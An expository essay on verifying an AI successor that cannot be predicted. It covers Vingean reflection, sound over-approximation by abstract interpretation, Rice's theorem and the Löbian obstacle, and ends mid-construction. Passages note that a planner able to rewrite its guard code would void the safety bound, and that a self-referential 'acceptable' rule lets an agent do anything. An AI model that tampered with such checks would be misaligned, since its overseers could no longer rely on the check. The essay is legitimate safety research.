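# Verifying a successor AI by sound over-approximation instead of simulation

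## The problem of checking a successor that cannot be predicted

Successor verification is the task of deciding whether an AI system may run when nobody can foresee everything it will do. It arises whenever one system builds or rewrites another, as when an agent proposes a patch to its own code or a model designs the training run for its replacement. The *predecessor* is the system that decides whether the *successor* may run. The successor may be a separate machine or a modified version of the predecessor. Sometimes human designers make the decision with the predecessor's help, but the difficulty is much the same.

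One proposal borrows from static program analysis, which works out facts about programs from their text without running them. An analyzer can compute an *over-approximation*, a set that provably contains everything a program could do, along with some things it could not. The predecessor would compute this set for the successor and approve the successor only if everything in the set is acceptable.

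The problem has a longer history in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized decision-making systems. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, modeled self-modification with agents that approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, including in their goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explained why this approval matters so much. Instead of specifying a superintelligent system directly, people may build a generally intelligent system that goes on to create one. The reliability of the final system would then depend on how well the initial one reasoned about what it was creating.

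### Why running the successor first does not settle the matter

A natural way to check an unfamiliar program is to run it somewhere harmless and watch. This catches many faults, but limits on resources, coverage and time make it problematic as grounds for approval.

A faithful simulation repeats the successor's computation step by step, so it takes about as much computation as running the successor. It also shows the predecessor only what the successor does on the inputs supplied. Even a function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take some 10²² years. A system that reads documents and talks to people has vastly more possible inputs. The course notes *Handout 9 (Static Analysis)* quote Edsger Dijkstra, who called testing an effective way to show the presence of bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing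 their absence."

The test setting can also leave out something that matters. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm (a search procedure that breeds and mutates candidate designs) to design an oscillator. The winning design used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. The search would never have found this design on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. Similarly, a predecessor that tests its successor in a simplified world may not learn how the successor would behave in the real one.

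A simulation can also cover only finitely many steps, but a program may never halt, and an AI system that works continuously is not supposed to. If the successor must never take a certain action, simulating a million steps without seeing that action does not rule it out at the next step.

### Vingean reflection

Without simulating a more capable successor, a predecessor probably cannot work out what the successor would do. The online encyclopedia Arbital explains why with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play chess at least as well by making those moves. So its programmers, in building a superhuman player, gave up the ability to foresee its moves unaided. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states more generally that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent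 agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a story about a mind much greater than his own.

A reader's comment on that page correctly points out that a person with enough paper and patience could predict every one of Deep Blue's moves by doing its calculations by hand. But that person would be running Deep Blue, very slowly. The principle is best read as saying that the predecessor cannot expect to learn the successor's exact choices with much less computation than it takes to compute them. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* notes that the principle may fail in a domain so simple and closed that the best play is already common knowledge. Noughts and crosses is an example.

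Deep Blue's programmers still knew that it would try to win, and they grew surer of the final result as they grew less sure of its next move. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary opponent, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random according to the probabilities you assigned to Deep Blue's possible moves before that turn. You have the same expectations about each player's next move, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you suspect it saw something you missed, but if RandomBlue does, you expect to win sooner. What you know about the outcome must therefore come from knowing how Deep Blue chooses its moves, rather than from your guesses about individual moves.

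*Vingean reflection* is reasoning about an agent whose exact actions the reasoner cannot foresee, especially an agent similar to the reasoner. Soares and Fallenstein made it one of the main problems of their research agenda. They argued that naive methods miss the difficulty because these methods have the parent AI check what its successor would do in every scenario. If the parent could do that, it would already know all the successor's actions, and the successor would not be smarter in any way.

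In the theory of tiling agents this turns into a rule about the form of the argument for approval: the successor's observations, internal states and actions may appear only inside quantifiers, that is, within phrases such as "for every" and "there is some." The predecessor may not argue "the successor will see this, then do that, and that is fine." It has to argue for something like this:

> For every observation *o* and every action *a*: if the successor would take *a* after observing *o*, then *a* is acceptable.

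A reasoner can sometimes establish such a sentence without knowing any of the successor's actions. Suppose the successor controls a heater, and the last line of its program replaces any setting above 100 with 100. The program then never outputs a setting above 100, whatever the earlier code computes. So the rule forbids only one way of gaining confidence, enumerating the actions, and leaves open what should replace it.

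### Three routes to a decision

*Testing* still enumerates cases, but only some of them. The predecessor runs the successor, or a simulation of it, on as many inputs and for as many steps as its resources allow. A violation found in a faithful run is real, and the input that caused it is known. No other method gives such direct evidence. Tests that find no violations settle only the cases tried, and any broader conclusion assumes that the untried cases resemble them.

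The predecessor can use *proof* to check the successor's reasoning. If it can prove that the successor acts only on sound conclusions about what serves their common goal, it does not need to know those conclusions. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) reviews work on agents of this type. Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behavior entirely on formal proofs, but considered proofs the best available model of abstract reasoning about a successor. Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, blocks the most straightforward version of the argument that the successor's reasoning is sound because it matches the predecessor's own sound reasoning. Later work has tried to avoid this obstacle by changing the kind of agent. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results for agents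 that maximize expected utility instead of looking for proofs.

A more modest approach is to prove something only about a particular change. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes programs that can rewrite their own interpreter, the part that gives their instructions meaning. Each rewrite must come with a proof that a small trusted program can check. In Amin's example, the proof must show that the change extends the old interpreter without altering what it already did. One accepted change lets a number act as a multiplication, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. A change that would double every numerical result has no such proof, so it is rejected. Whoever proposes a change must find the proof, and Amin expects language models to do much of that work.

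In *bounding*, the predecessor computes an over-approximation of the successor's behavior and checks all of it, without having to predict the successor's exact actions or judge the quality of its reasoning. For example, a chess beginner cannot predict Deep Blue's next move, but if the program picks only from a list of legal moves and the position allows twenty, its choice must be one of those twenty. The beginner can conclude that Deep Blue will not move a bishop along a row, but not that it will win, because some of the twenty moves lose. Bounding is therefore best suited to checking prohibitions and provides little information about how well the successor performs. The technique is mature, at least for conventional programs. *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning* (Urban, 2025) lists aviation, space, nuclear and automotive software among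 its uses.

### Soundness, completeness and false alarms

Urban introduces the basic notions with a shopping bill, which can be adapted to a successor. Suppose the successor is a purchasing program that will buy four items, at $9.95, $35.85, $24.95 and $4.85, for a total of $75.60. The predecessor requires that the program never spend more than a fixed limit. This requirement is the *specification*, the exact statement of what the successor must or must not do. It is also a *safety property*, a specification that something never happens. Any violation shows up after finitely many steps, when the running total passes the limit. "The program eventually buys all four items" is not a safety property, because however many steps have passed, the program may still buy the remaining items later.

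A *checker* is a program that always halts and answers "accept" or "not accepted" for a proposed successor. The checker in this example rounds every price up to the next ten dollars, adds the results to get 10 + 40 + 30 + 10 = 90, and accepts if 90 is within the limit. The program would spend only $75.60. With a limit of $100, the checker correctly accepts. With a limit of $70, it does not accept, which is also correct because the program would overspend. With a limit of $80, it does not accept even though the program would stay within the limit. This refusal is a *false alarm*, caused by a total of $90 that belongs to the over-approximation but that the program never reaches.

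The checker is *sound*, meaning that everything it accepts satisfies the specification. Rounding up never makes a bill smaller, so if the rounded bill is within the limit, the real one is too. The checker is not *complete*, because a complete checker accepts everything that satisfies the specification, and this one rejects a program that stays within the $80 limit. Rounding to the nearest ten dollars would give the right answer for the $80 limit, but it would make the checker unsound. The rounded bill would be 10 + 40 + 20 + 0 = 70, so with a limit of $72 the checker would approve a program that spends $75.60. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that refuses everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

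Rounding is useful when the prices can vary; if all four were fixed, we could just add them up. Suppose the third item may cost anything between $20 and $30 on the day, and the others vary within their own ranges. An exact sum covers a single day's purchase, while the figure of $90 covers every possible day. An over-approximation has the same advantage over a simulation, but it can raise false alarms.

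### What Rice's theorem rules out

No checker for AI successors can be both sound and complete if the successors can be arbitrary programs. Suppose a checker could always tell correctly whether a successor will ever delete a certain file. Take any program *P* that has no access to the file, and write a successor that runs *P* to the end and then deletes the file. This successor deletes the file if and only if *P* halts, so the checker's answer would reveal whether *P* halts. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine this for every *P*.

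Henry Gordon Rice showed that this problem is general. His theorem covers every property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on what a program computes, not how it is written. For any such property, no program can take an arbitrary program, always halt, and always correctly decide whether that program has the property. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato proved a version of the theorem for static analyzers in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the theorem to successors and concludes that every always-halting evaluator of improvement is unsound or incomplete. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about automated gates for updates in *The Self-Improvement Problem*.

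Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always halts with a correct yes or no, but it allows one that always halts and never wrongly accepts, so long as it may sometimes answer "unsure." Møller and Schwartzbach write in *Static Program Analysis* that automated reasoning about software must generally involve approximation. The designer of a checker can choose the direction in which it errs. Urban likewise describes static analyzers as answering either "yes" or "unknown." For the file example, a crude checker could accept only successors whose text contains no instruction that can delete or overwrite files. Rice's theorem does not apply to this check, because it concerns the program's text rather than its behavior. The checker would be sound if the language offers no other way to delete a file, but it would refuse any successor that contains such an instruction, even in a branch that never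 runs.

If the checker is unsure about a successor, the predecessor has to refuse it. This is a sensible way to err, because a mistaken approval may be impossible to undo, whereas a mistaken refusal loses the good a better successor would have done. Still, a checker that refuses nearly every useful successor is little better than a policy of never building one. Rice's theorem doesn't determine how many safe successors a sound checker must refuse, since that depends on the checker and the successors it checks. Can bounding everything a successor could do replace testing it and proving that it reasons correctly, and how much computation would that take and how many safe successors would be refused?

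## How a sound over-approximation is computed

The standard method for bounding a program's behavior is *abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) presented the method as a common framework for program analyses that had seemed unrelated. An analyzer works through a program in roughly the order a computer would, but instead of single values it handles descriptions that cover many values at once, such as "between 0 and 10."

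A small spending agent can illustrate every step. It buys things in whole dollars, and the specification is that its total spending never exceeds $100.

```
spent = 0
repeat forever:
    r = planner's output, clamped to 0..10
    t = spent + r
    if t ≤ 100 then spent = t
```

The planner may be a neural network, a search procedure or anything else that returns a number. Clamping replaces an output below 0 with 0 and an output above 10 with 10. When a purchase would take the total past 100, the program skips it and leaves `spent` unchanged. Spending therefore stays within the limit. The task is to have a checker prove this without running the planner.

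### Reachable states as a least fixed point

A *state* is a snapshot of the program's memory together with the line it has reached. The program can break its limit only by reaching a state in which `spent` is above 100, so ideally the analyzer would compute the set of all reachable states. Urban builds this set from the starting states, *I*, and a function called post, which takes a set of states *X* to all the states that the program can enter in one step from a state in *X*. Together they give

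> F(X) = I ∪ post(X).

Applying F to the empty set gives the starting states. Applying F again to each result adds the states one step further away. The reachable states are all those that appear after some finite number of applications. Applying F to the set of reachable states returns the same set, which makes it a *fixed point* of F.

In the spending program, if we count one pass through the loop as a step, record only the value of `spent` at the top of the loop, and allow the planner to return anything, then applying F repeatedly gives {0}, {0, …, 10}, {0, …, 20} and so on up to {0, …, 100}, where the set stops growing. F has other fixed points, such as {0, …, 100} with 500 added, because if `spent` started at 500, every purchase would fail the test and the value would stay at 500. But the program never reaches 500. The reachable set is the *least* fixed point, which is contained in all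 the others.

Letting the planner return anything is already an over-approximation. A particular planner might never spend more than $40 in total, but the permissive version of the program isn't held to that limit. It can do everything the real program can, so its reachable states include all of the real program's.

A checker could list the 101 values in this example. Most real programs have far too many states to list, and no algorithm computes the reachable set exactly for every program. The analyzer therefore looks for a larger set that it can describe briefly.

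### Abstract domains and the soundness condition

An *abstract domain* is the family of descriptions that an analyzer uses to represent sets of states. In the interval domain, a description gives a lower and an upper bound for each variable. The *concretization* map, γ, takes a description to the set of states it covers, so γ([3, 20]) is the set of eighteen whole numbers from 3 to 20. The *abstraction* map, α, takes a set to the tightest description that covers it, so α({3, 7, 20}) is [3, 20]. Applying α and then γ to {3, 7, 20} adds fifteen numbers that were not in the original set, because the interval stores only the two bounds.

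Cousot and Cousot (2002), in *On Abstraction in Software Verification*, require the two maps to fit together in the following way, for every set *c* and description *a*:

> α(c) ⊑ a exactly when c ⊆ γ(a)

Here ⊑ means "is at least as tight as." Mathematicians call such a pair of maps a Galois connection, and it guarantees that every set has a best description. Some useful domains lack this guarantee. For example, no polygon is the smallest one around a disk, because you can always cut off another corner. Cousot and Cousot explain in *Abstract Interpretation* (2014) that designers can work with γ alone in such cases. That is enough for soundness, which only requires that a description cover the whole set it describes.

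The analyzer also needs a *transfer function* for each kind of program step, a rule for how the step changes a description. Write *f* for the effect of the real step on a set of states and *f*# for the rule. The rule is sound if, for every description *a*,

> f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)).

If you run the real step on any state that the old description covers, the new description must cover the result. The interval rule for addition, [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d], is sound because the sum of two numbers within their bounds always lies within the summed bounds.

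Rules that look obvious can fail this condition. Cousot and Cousot mention an early analysis of signs that used the rule "negative times positive is negative." If "positive" includes zero, the rule misses a possible result, as their counterexample −1 × 0 = 0 shows.

### From sound steps to a sound analysis

Suppose the program performs step *f* and then step *g*, and the analyzer has a sound rule for each. Then

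> g(f(γ(a))) ⊆ g(γ(f#(a))) ⊆ γ(g#(f#(a))).

The first inclusion holds because *f*# is sound and because giving *g* more starting states can only add results. The second holds because *g*# is sound. The same argument extends to any number of steps, so if the rule for each kind of instruction is sound, the analysis is sound for every sequence of instructions. Urban and Miné (2021) call this soundness by construction in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*.

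Precision doesn't carry over in the same way. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Mauborgne and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of replacing X with X − 0.2X when X lies in [0, 1]. The interval rules for multiplication and subtraction are each as tight as possible. Multiplication gives [0, 0.2], and subtracting this from [0, 1] gives [−0.2, 1], but the true range is [0, 0.8]. The intervals don't record that both terms contain the same X, so the subtraction rule has to allow for X being 0 in one term and 1 in the other. The analyzer avoids this loss by first simplifying the expression to 0.8X.

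At a branch, the analyzer follows both sides, narrowing its description by assuming the test is true on one side and false on the other. It then *joins* the results into a description that covers both. Joining [0, 10] with [50, 60] gives [0, 60], which includes 39 whole numbers that neither side can produce. *Using Bounded Model Checking to Focus Fixpoint Iterations* (Monniaux and Gonnord, 2011) shows how this leads to a false alarm in a program that divides by *x* only when *x* is at least 0.01 or at most −0.01. Any single interval that covers both possibilities also covers zero, so an interval analyzer cannot rule out a division by zero. The analyzer could avoid the join by analyzing every path separately, but *n* tests in a row can produce 2ⁿ paths.

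### The spending loop, round by round

For a loop, the analyzer starts from the initial description, passes it through the body, joins the result with the initial description and repeats. Here is what happens to the spending program in the interval domain:

| Round | `spent` at the top | `t` | `spent` if t ≤ 100 | `spent` if t > 100 | After the join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 0] | [0, 10] | [0, 10] | impossible | [0, 10] |
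| 2 | [0, 10] | [0, 20] | [0, 20] | impossible | [0, 20] |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 10 | [0, 90] | [0, 100] | [0, 100] | impossible | [0, 100] |
| 11 | [0, 100] | [0, 110] | [0, 100] | [0, 100] | [0, 100] |

The upper bound rises by 10 a round until it reaches 100. In round 11, `t` can exceed 100 for the first time. If it does, the program leaves `spent` unchanged, in [0, 100]. Otherwise, the new value is also in [0, 100]. The description no longer changes, so the analyzer stops.

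Eleven rounds are enough to cover every state the program can reach, even though it runs forever. F# denotes one full round of the analysis, including the join with the initial description, and *a* denotes the current description. The analysis stops when F#(*a*) ⊑ *a*. At that point, *a* covers the starting states, and every step from a state that *a* covers leads to another state that *a* covers. By induction, *a* covers every state the program can reach. Cousot and Cousot (2002) prove the general theorem in a few lines, showing that the least fixed point of the abstract computation always covers the least fixed point of the concrete one.

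A description *a* that passes the test F#(a) ⊑ a is sound however the analyzer found it, even by guessing. Anyone who receives the interval [0, 100] can confirm it with a single round. The analyzer can therefore take shortcuts in its search.

### Widening and narrowing

With a limit of ten billion dollars, the same iteration would take about a billion rounds. If the programmer had forgotten the test altogether, the upper bound would rise forever. A domain with finitely many descriptions would guarantee that the iteration stops, since a growing sequence must eventually run out of new ones, but Cousot and Cousot (2002) show that no such domain can give the exact answer for every program that counts from 0 up to some constant *n*. A designer can supply a finite domain that contains the right interval for any one *n*, but a single analyzer that is exact for every *n* needs infinitely many intervals,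 and therefore some way of cutting the iteration short.

*Widening*, written ∇, deliberately moves to a looser description. Cousot's *Abstracting Induction by Extrapolation and Interpolation* gives three requirements for it. The result of X ∇ Y must cover Y. If Y is at least as tight as X, the result must be X, so that the analyzer keeps a solution once it has one. Repeated widening must also stop changing the result after finitely many rounds, whatever sequence of descriptions it meets. The basic widening for intervals keeps any bound that has not moved and makes any other bound infinite.

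On the spending program, the first round takes [0, 0] to [0, 10]. The lower bound has held and the upper bound has moved, so

> [0, 0] ∇ [0, 10] = [0, ∞).

In the next round, the branch with t ≤ 100 gives [0, 100], the other branch leaves `spent` in [0, ∞), and the join is [0, ∞). The analysis finishes after two rounds with a sound but useless answer, and a checker that relied on it would reject a safe program.

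Analyzers normally try to repair such losses by *narrowing*, which in its simplest form means applying F# again to the widened description. If a description covers all reachable states, so does the result of applying F# again, because the reachable states are a fixed point. *Relational Abstract Domains for the Detection of Floating-Point Run-Time Errors* points out that the analyzer can stop at any point and keep the current description.

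Narrowing fails here because the program carries on with `spent` unchanged when a purchase would break the limit. Any value above 100 would stay where it was, as 500 did earlier, so [0, ∞) is a fixed point and further rounds have no effect. Narrowing would work if the program instead stopped the first time a purchase would break the limit. Only the branch with t ≤ 100 would then return to the top of the loop, and one more round would replace [0, ∞) with [0, 100].

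Real software has the same problem. Monniaux and Gonnord simplified a fragment of an industrial program in which an index goes up by one and returns to 0 when it reaches 100. If every pass through the loop updates the index, widening followed by narrowing gives the exact range, [0, 99]. In the original design, some passes leave the index unchanged, which is enough to keep the computed range at [0, ∞) even after narrowing.

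The interval domain is not to blame in either case, since [0, 100] and [0, 99] are perfectly good intervals. As *Completeness in static analysis by abstract interpretation, a personal point of view* (2022) observes of a similar loop, the fault lies in the iteration with widening. A better widening can therefore help. Blanchet and colleagues use a finite list of *thresholds*, and a moving upper bound jumps to the next threshold on the list rather than straight to infinity. If the list for the spending program contains 0, 100 and ∞, the first jump is

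> [0, 0] ∇ [0, 10] = [0, 100].

The next round is the same as round 11 in the table. It returns [0, 100], and the analysis ends. The analysis would take just as few rounds with a limit of ten billion, if ten billion were on the list.

The analyzer can take thresholds from the constants in the program's comparisons, which here gives 100 from the test t ≤ 100. Monniaux and Gonnord warn that this works only when the useful value appears in the program's text as a constant. Blanchet and colleagues chose thresholds that grow by a fixed factor. With powers of two, the upper bound for the spending program would go from 0 to 16, 32, 64 and then 128, and stay there. Narrowing could not lower it, because the program would also leave a value of 128 unchanged. The checker could prove that spending never exceeds $128, but it would raise a false alarm for the $100 limit.

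Giving an analyzer a more precise starting point doesn't guarantee a more precise result, because widening can give a looser bound when it starts from a tighter interval. In Cousot's example, [0, 2] ∇ [2, 2] is [0, 2], but [0, 1] ∇ [2, 2] is [0, ∞). He proves that any widening that meets the three conditions will sometimes lose precision this way, although the result remains sound.

### Signs, intervals, octagons and polyhedra

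Intervals were enough for the spending limit, given the right threshold, but signs would not have been, because they can express only that `spent` is non-negative. Neither signs nor intervals can represent relations between variables, which other specifications depend on.

Urban runs three domains on a program that divides *a* by *b* through repeated subtraction. The program sets *r* to *a* and, while r ≥ b, replaces *r* with r − b. The goal is to prove that *r* never becomes negative. Signs and intervals can't prove this because they record only that *r* and *b* are non-negative, and the difference of two non-negative numbers can be negative. *Polyhedra* are descriptions made of any number of linear inequalities, so they can keep r ≥ b from the loop test, which implies r − b ≥ 0.

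*Octagons* are a compromise that allows only inequalities of the form ±x ± y ≤ c, with at most two variables and coefficients of 1 or −1. In two dimensions, the resulting shapes have at most eight sides. An example program in Miné's *The Octagon Abstract Domain* simulates a random walk of *m* steps and records the final position in an array indexed from −m to m. The analyzer must show that the position *a* always satisfies −m ≤ a ≤ m. Because *m* is unknown during the analysis, numerical bounds on *a* can't prove this, but an octagon can express the required inequalities. Inequalities of this kind would also be needed to verify that spending stays within a limit the user enters at the start.

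The four domains give different results on a countdown loop from Cousot and Cousot (2002). In each pass, *x* starts at 100 and falls by 1, while *y* starts at −200 and rises by 2. The loop ends when *x* is 0, and *y* is then also 0 because 2x + y = 0 throughout. The last column of the table shows which values of *y* remain possible when the exit condition x = 0 is added to each domain's tightest description of the states at the top of the loop. The complexity figures for intervals, octagons and polyhedra come from Miné.

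| Domain | Facts it can express | Cost with *n* variables | What remains possible for *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | x ≥ 0, x = 0, x < 0 and the like | linear | y ≤ 0 |
| Intervals | a ≤ x ≤ b | linear | −200 ≤ y ≤ 0 |
| Octagons | ±x ± y ≤ c | memory grows as n², time as n³ | −100 ≤ y ≤ 0 |
| Polyhedra | any linear inequality | exponential in practice | y = 0 |

These computational requirements matter in large programs. The main program that Blanchet and colleagues analyzed had 132,000 lines of C and about 10,000 global variables. Miné stores an octagon as a table with two rows and two columns for each variable, so one octagon covering all of them would have 400 million entries. Blanchet and colleagues instead used 2,600 small octagons with four variables each on average. Only 400 of these improved the result, and reusing the list of useful ones cut the analysis time from an hour and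 forty minutes to forty minutes.

*Analyzing the Analyzers* (Zheng and Yao, 2026) counts states to measure how much precision the extra computation adds. In one example, two positive whole numbers must have a product of at most 6. Fourteen pairs qualify, but the tightest intervals, 1 to 6 for each number, admit 36. Across 2,006 formulas from two program analyzers, the average precision score was 76.1% for intervals and 77.2% for octagons. The median analysis time was 0.48 seconds for intervals and 4.65 seconds for octagons.

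That is a small gain for almost ten times the work, so it makes sense to try intervals first. Octagons may still be needed often, because an average over states gives little weight to the one inequality that a proof depends on, such as r ≥ b in the division program. Zheng and Yao also left out 1,094 formulas, about a third of the original collection, to keep analysis times manageable, and the harder formulas may behave differently.

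In practice, analyzers combine domains. Blanchet and colleagues started with an analyzer that raised 1,200 false alarms on their main program. After they added octagons and several more specialized domains and improved the widening, 11 alarms remained. The analyzer, which became known as Astrée, now uses more than 40 domains and handles avionics programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms, according to Urban and Miné.

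### A bound that does not depend on the planner

The derivation of [0, 100] used only one fact about *r*, that it lies between 0 and 10. The clamp guarantees this whatever the planner returns, so the bound holds whether the planner picks numbers at random, far outperforms any human, or is trying to overspend. Because the calculation uses nothing about the planner itself, a larger planner doesn't make the analysis slower.

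This is the kind of argument Vingean reflection requires, because the planner's outputs appear only in the phrase "for every *r* from 0 to 10."

The control software that Blanchet and colleagues analyzed has a similar structure. It runs in an endless loop, and in each pass it reads inputs from sensors, much as the spending program reads its planner's output, then computes and writes its own outputs. The analyzer cannot predict the sensor readings, so the user supplies a range for each relevant input and the analysis covers every value in that range.

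This is valid only if the planner influences the rest of the program solely through the number it returns. If it could also write to the memory that holds `spent`, or rewrite the line with the test, a sound analysis would have to include those actions among the program's possible steps and could no longer prove the bound. Much of the design's safety comes from the few lines around the planner and from whatever keeps the planner from altering them.

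Ignoring the planner can also cause false alarms. If the specification allowed only $50, the checker would reject the program even if the planner never spent more than $40. To avoid this, the analyzer would have to analyze the planner itself, which for a neural network requires transfer functions for its layers.

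## Why a successor's own proofs cannot simply be trusted

The bound on the spending program held whatever the planner chose, but it did not show whether the purchases were any good. A predecessor that wants its successor to achieve something has to rely on the successor's judgment. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that a predecessor using the same methods of proof as its successor cannot justify this reliance by arguing that the successor acts only on what it has proved. They called this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*.

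Proof matters here because a system may modify itself many times. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of the tiling agents paper, points out that if each modification carries an independent risk of catastrophe, the total risk grows. With a risk of one in a thousand per change, a thousand changes bring the total to about 63%. Testing on sample problems leaves some such risk every time. Proofs are as reliable as their axioms, so if the axioms are true, a thousand proofs add no more risk than one.

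### The argument for approval

Suppose both agents write their proofs in the same formal theory, T. T contains Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, so it can express statements about its own proofs by encoding them as numbers. The notation □φ means "T proves φ." Both agents pursue a goal, G, and each acts only after proving in T that the action achieves G. The predecessor cannot foresee the successor's actions, so it must reason about all of them at once.

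| Step | In words | In symbols | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The successor takes some action. | does(a) for some a | its design |
| 2 | It takes an action only if it has proved that taking it achieves the goal. | for every a: does(a) → □(does(a) → G) | its design |
| 3 | If T proves that taking an action achieves the goal, then taking it does achieve the goal. | for every a: □(does(a) → G) → (does(a) → G) | trust in T |
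| 4 | Any action the successor takes achieves the goal. | for every a: does(a) → G | steps 2 and 3 |
| 5 | The goal is achieved. | G | steps 1 and 4 |

The predecessor can establish steps 1 and 2 by reading the successor's code. Step 3 has the form □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ is true"), which Löb's theorem restricts. Step 3 still looks like the safest of the five, because the predecessor relies on T for everything else it believes.

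### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that T can prove □φ → φ (if φ is provable in T, then φ) only if T already proves φ.

The proof uses three facts about provability:

- *Checking*: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ, because a proof is a finite object that T can verify.
- *Chaining*: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), because joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ.
- *Internal checking*: T proves □φ → □□φ, because T can carry out the reasoning behind the checking rule.

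It also needs a sentence L that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ." Gödel's encoding method produces such a sentence for every φ. Each line below is a theorem of T, given the assumption in line 1.

| Line | In symbols | In words | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □φ → φ | If φ is provable, it is true. | assumption |
| 2 | L ↔ (□L → φ) | L is true exactly when its provability would imply φ. | choice of L |
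| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | If L is provable, so is what it says. | line 2, checking, chaining |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | If L is provable, and provably so, then φ is provable. | line 3, chaining |
| 5 | □L → □□L | If L is provable, it is provably so. | internal checking |
| 6 | □L → □φ | If L is provable, φ is provable. | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □L → φ | If L is provable, φ is true. | lines 6 and 1 |
| 8 | L | L is true. | lines 7 and 2 |
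| 9 | □L | L is provable. | line 8, checking |
| 10 | φ | φ is true. | lines 7 and 9 |

The derivation works for any sentence φ, so if T proved □φ → φ for every φ, it would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1.

Step 3 of the approval argument uses the pattern only for sentences of the form does(a) → G, but this restriction doesn't avoid the problem. By Löb's theorem, T can prove step 3 only if it also proves does(a) → G for each particular action. If one available action is to wipe the disk, the predecessor would have to prove in advance either that the successor will never wipe it or that doing so would achieve the goal. It would have to do the same for every other action, which is the case-by-case checking that Vingean reflection was meant to avoid.

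Real agents have limited time, but capping the length of proofs does not remove the problem. For one sentence and one fixed cap, the predecessor can establish "if a proof this short exists, the sentence is true" by examining every proof up to that length, but this repeats the successor's search. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates a bounded version of Löb's theorem, due to Andrew Critch, that rules out a general shortcut. Let φ(k) be a statement about a number k. If a theory proves, for all k past some point, that φ(k) is true if it has a proof within the cap k, then past some later point the theory proves every φ(k) within the cap. The theorem also shows that two copies of a program that cooperates only after finding a short enough proof of the other's cooperation will cooperate, provided the cap is large enough.

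### Changing the rule for action

The difficulty arises even if the successor is no smarter than its predecessor and cannot act. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same theory. The assistant reports that it has proved a sentence A, which would allow the machine to take some action. Although the machine knows how the assistant works, it can conclude only that A is provable. To conclude A, it must fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the result.

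A simple remedy is to let the machine act on "A is provable" as well as on A. Weaver accepts that this handles the assistant's case, but it misses others. The machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable," which ought to be enough to act on, without being able to prove either half. It might also prove that each instance of a general rule is provable without being able to prove the rule itself.

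It can be dangerous to let an agent act on a proof that an action is "acceptable." Suppose the agent may take any acceptable action, and an action counts as acceptable if it is safe *or if T proves that it is acceptable*. This definition directly implies that any action T proves acceptable is acceptable, so by Löb's theorem T proves that every action is acceptable. The agent may therefore do anything, even though the definition seems only to defer the question until somebody proves safety.

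### Weaker theories and an unspecified number

The predecessor could use a stronger theory than its successor. Let T+1 be T with the added axioms "if T proves φ, then φ." An agent using T+1 can complete the approval argument for a successor using T, but that successor cannot approve another agent using T, so the chain of successors ends there. Starting from T+100 allows a hundred successors. Starting from a theory that includes the corresponding axioms for T+n, for every finite n, still allows only finitely many, because the first successor must use some particular T+n, which allows only n more.

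Each step down to a weaker theory also reduces what a successor can prove. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching tree that grows new branches in response. The player always wins eventually, whatever strategy they use. Peano arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any one height, but not for all heights at once. Adding the assumption that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true makes the general statement provable. A successor limited to Peano arithmetic therefore could not prove something that its predecessor could.

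Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for ways to continue the line of successors without this loss. In one construction, each theory trusts the next, so T₀ trusts T₁, T₁ trusts T₂, and so on. The simplest version is inconsistent. T₀ can prove that its own proofs would still work in T₁ with every index raised by one, so its trust in T₁ gives it a proof of its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem forbids. The repaired version adds a condition that Tₙ trusts the next theory only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard theory of sets. T₀ can verify this condition for any given n but not for all n together, which blocks the argument that made the first version inconsistent. However, T₀ also proves that the condition fails for some n, and hence that ZF is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician believes.

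Their other construction, *parametric polymorphism*, adds to T a symbol κ for a whole number that the theory never specifies. The new axioms, with □ now meaning provability in the enlarged theory, are

> if κ > 0, then □φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1).

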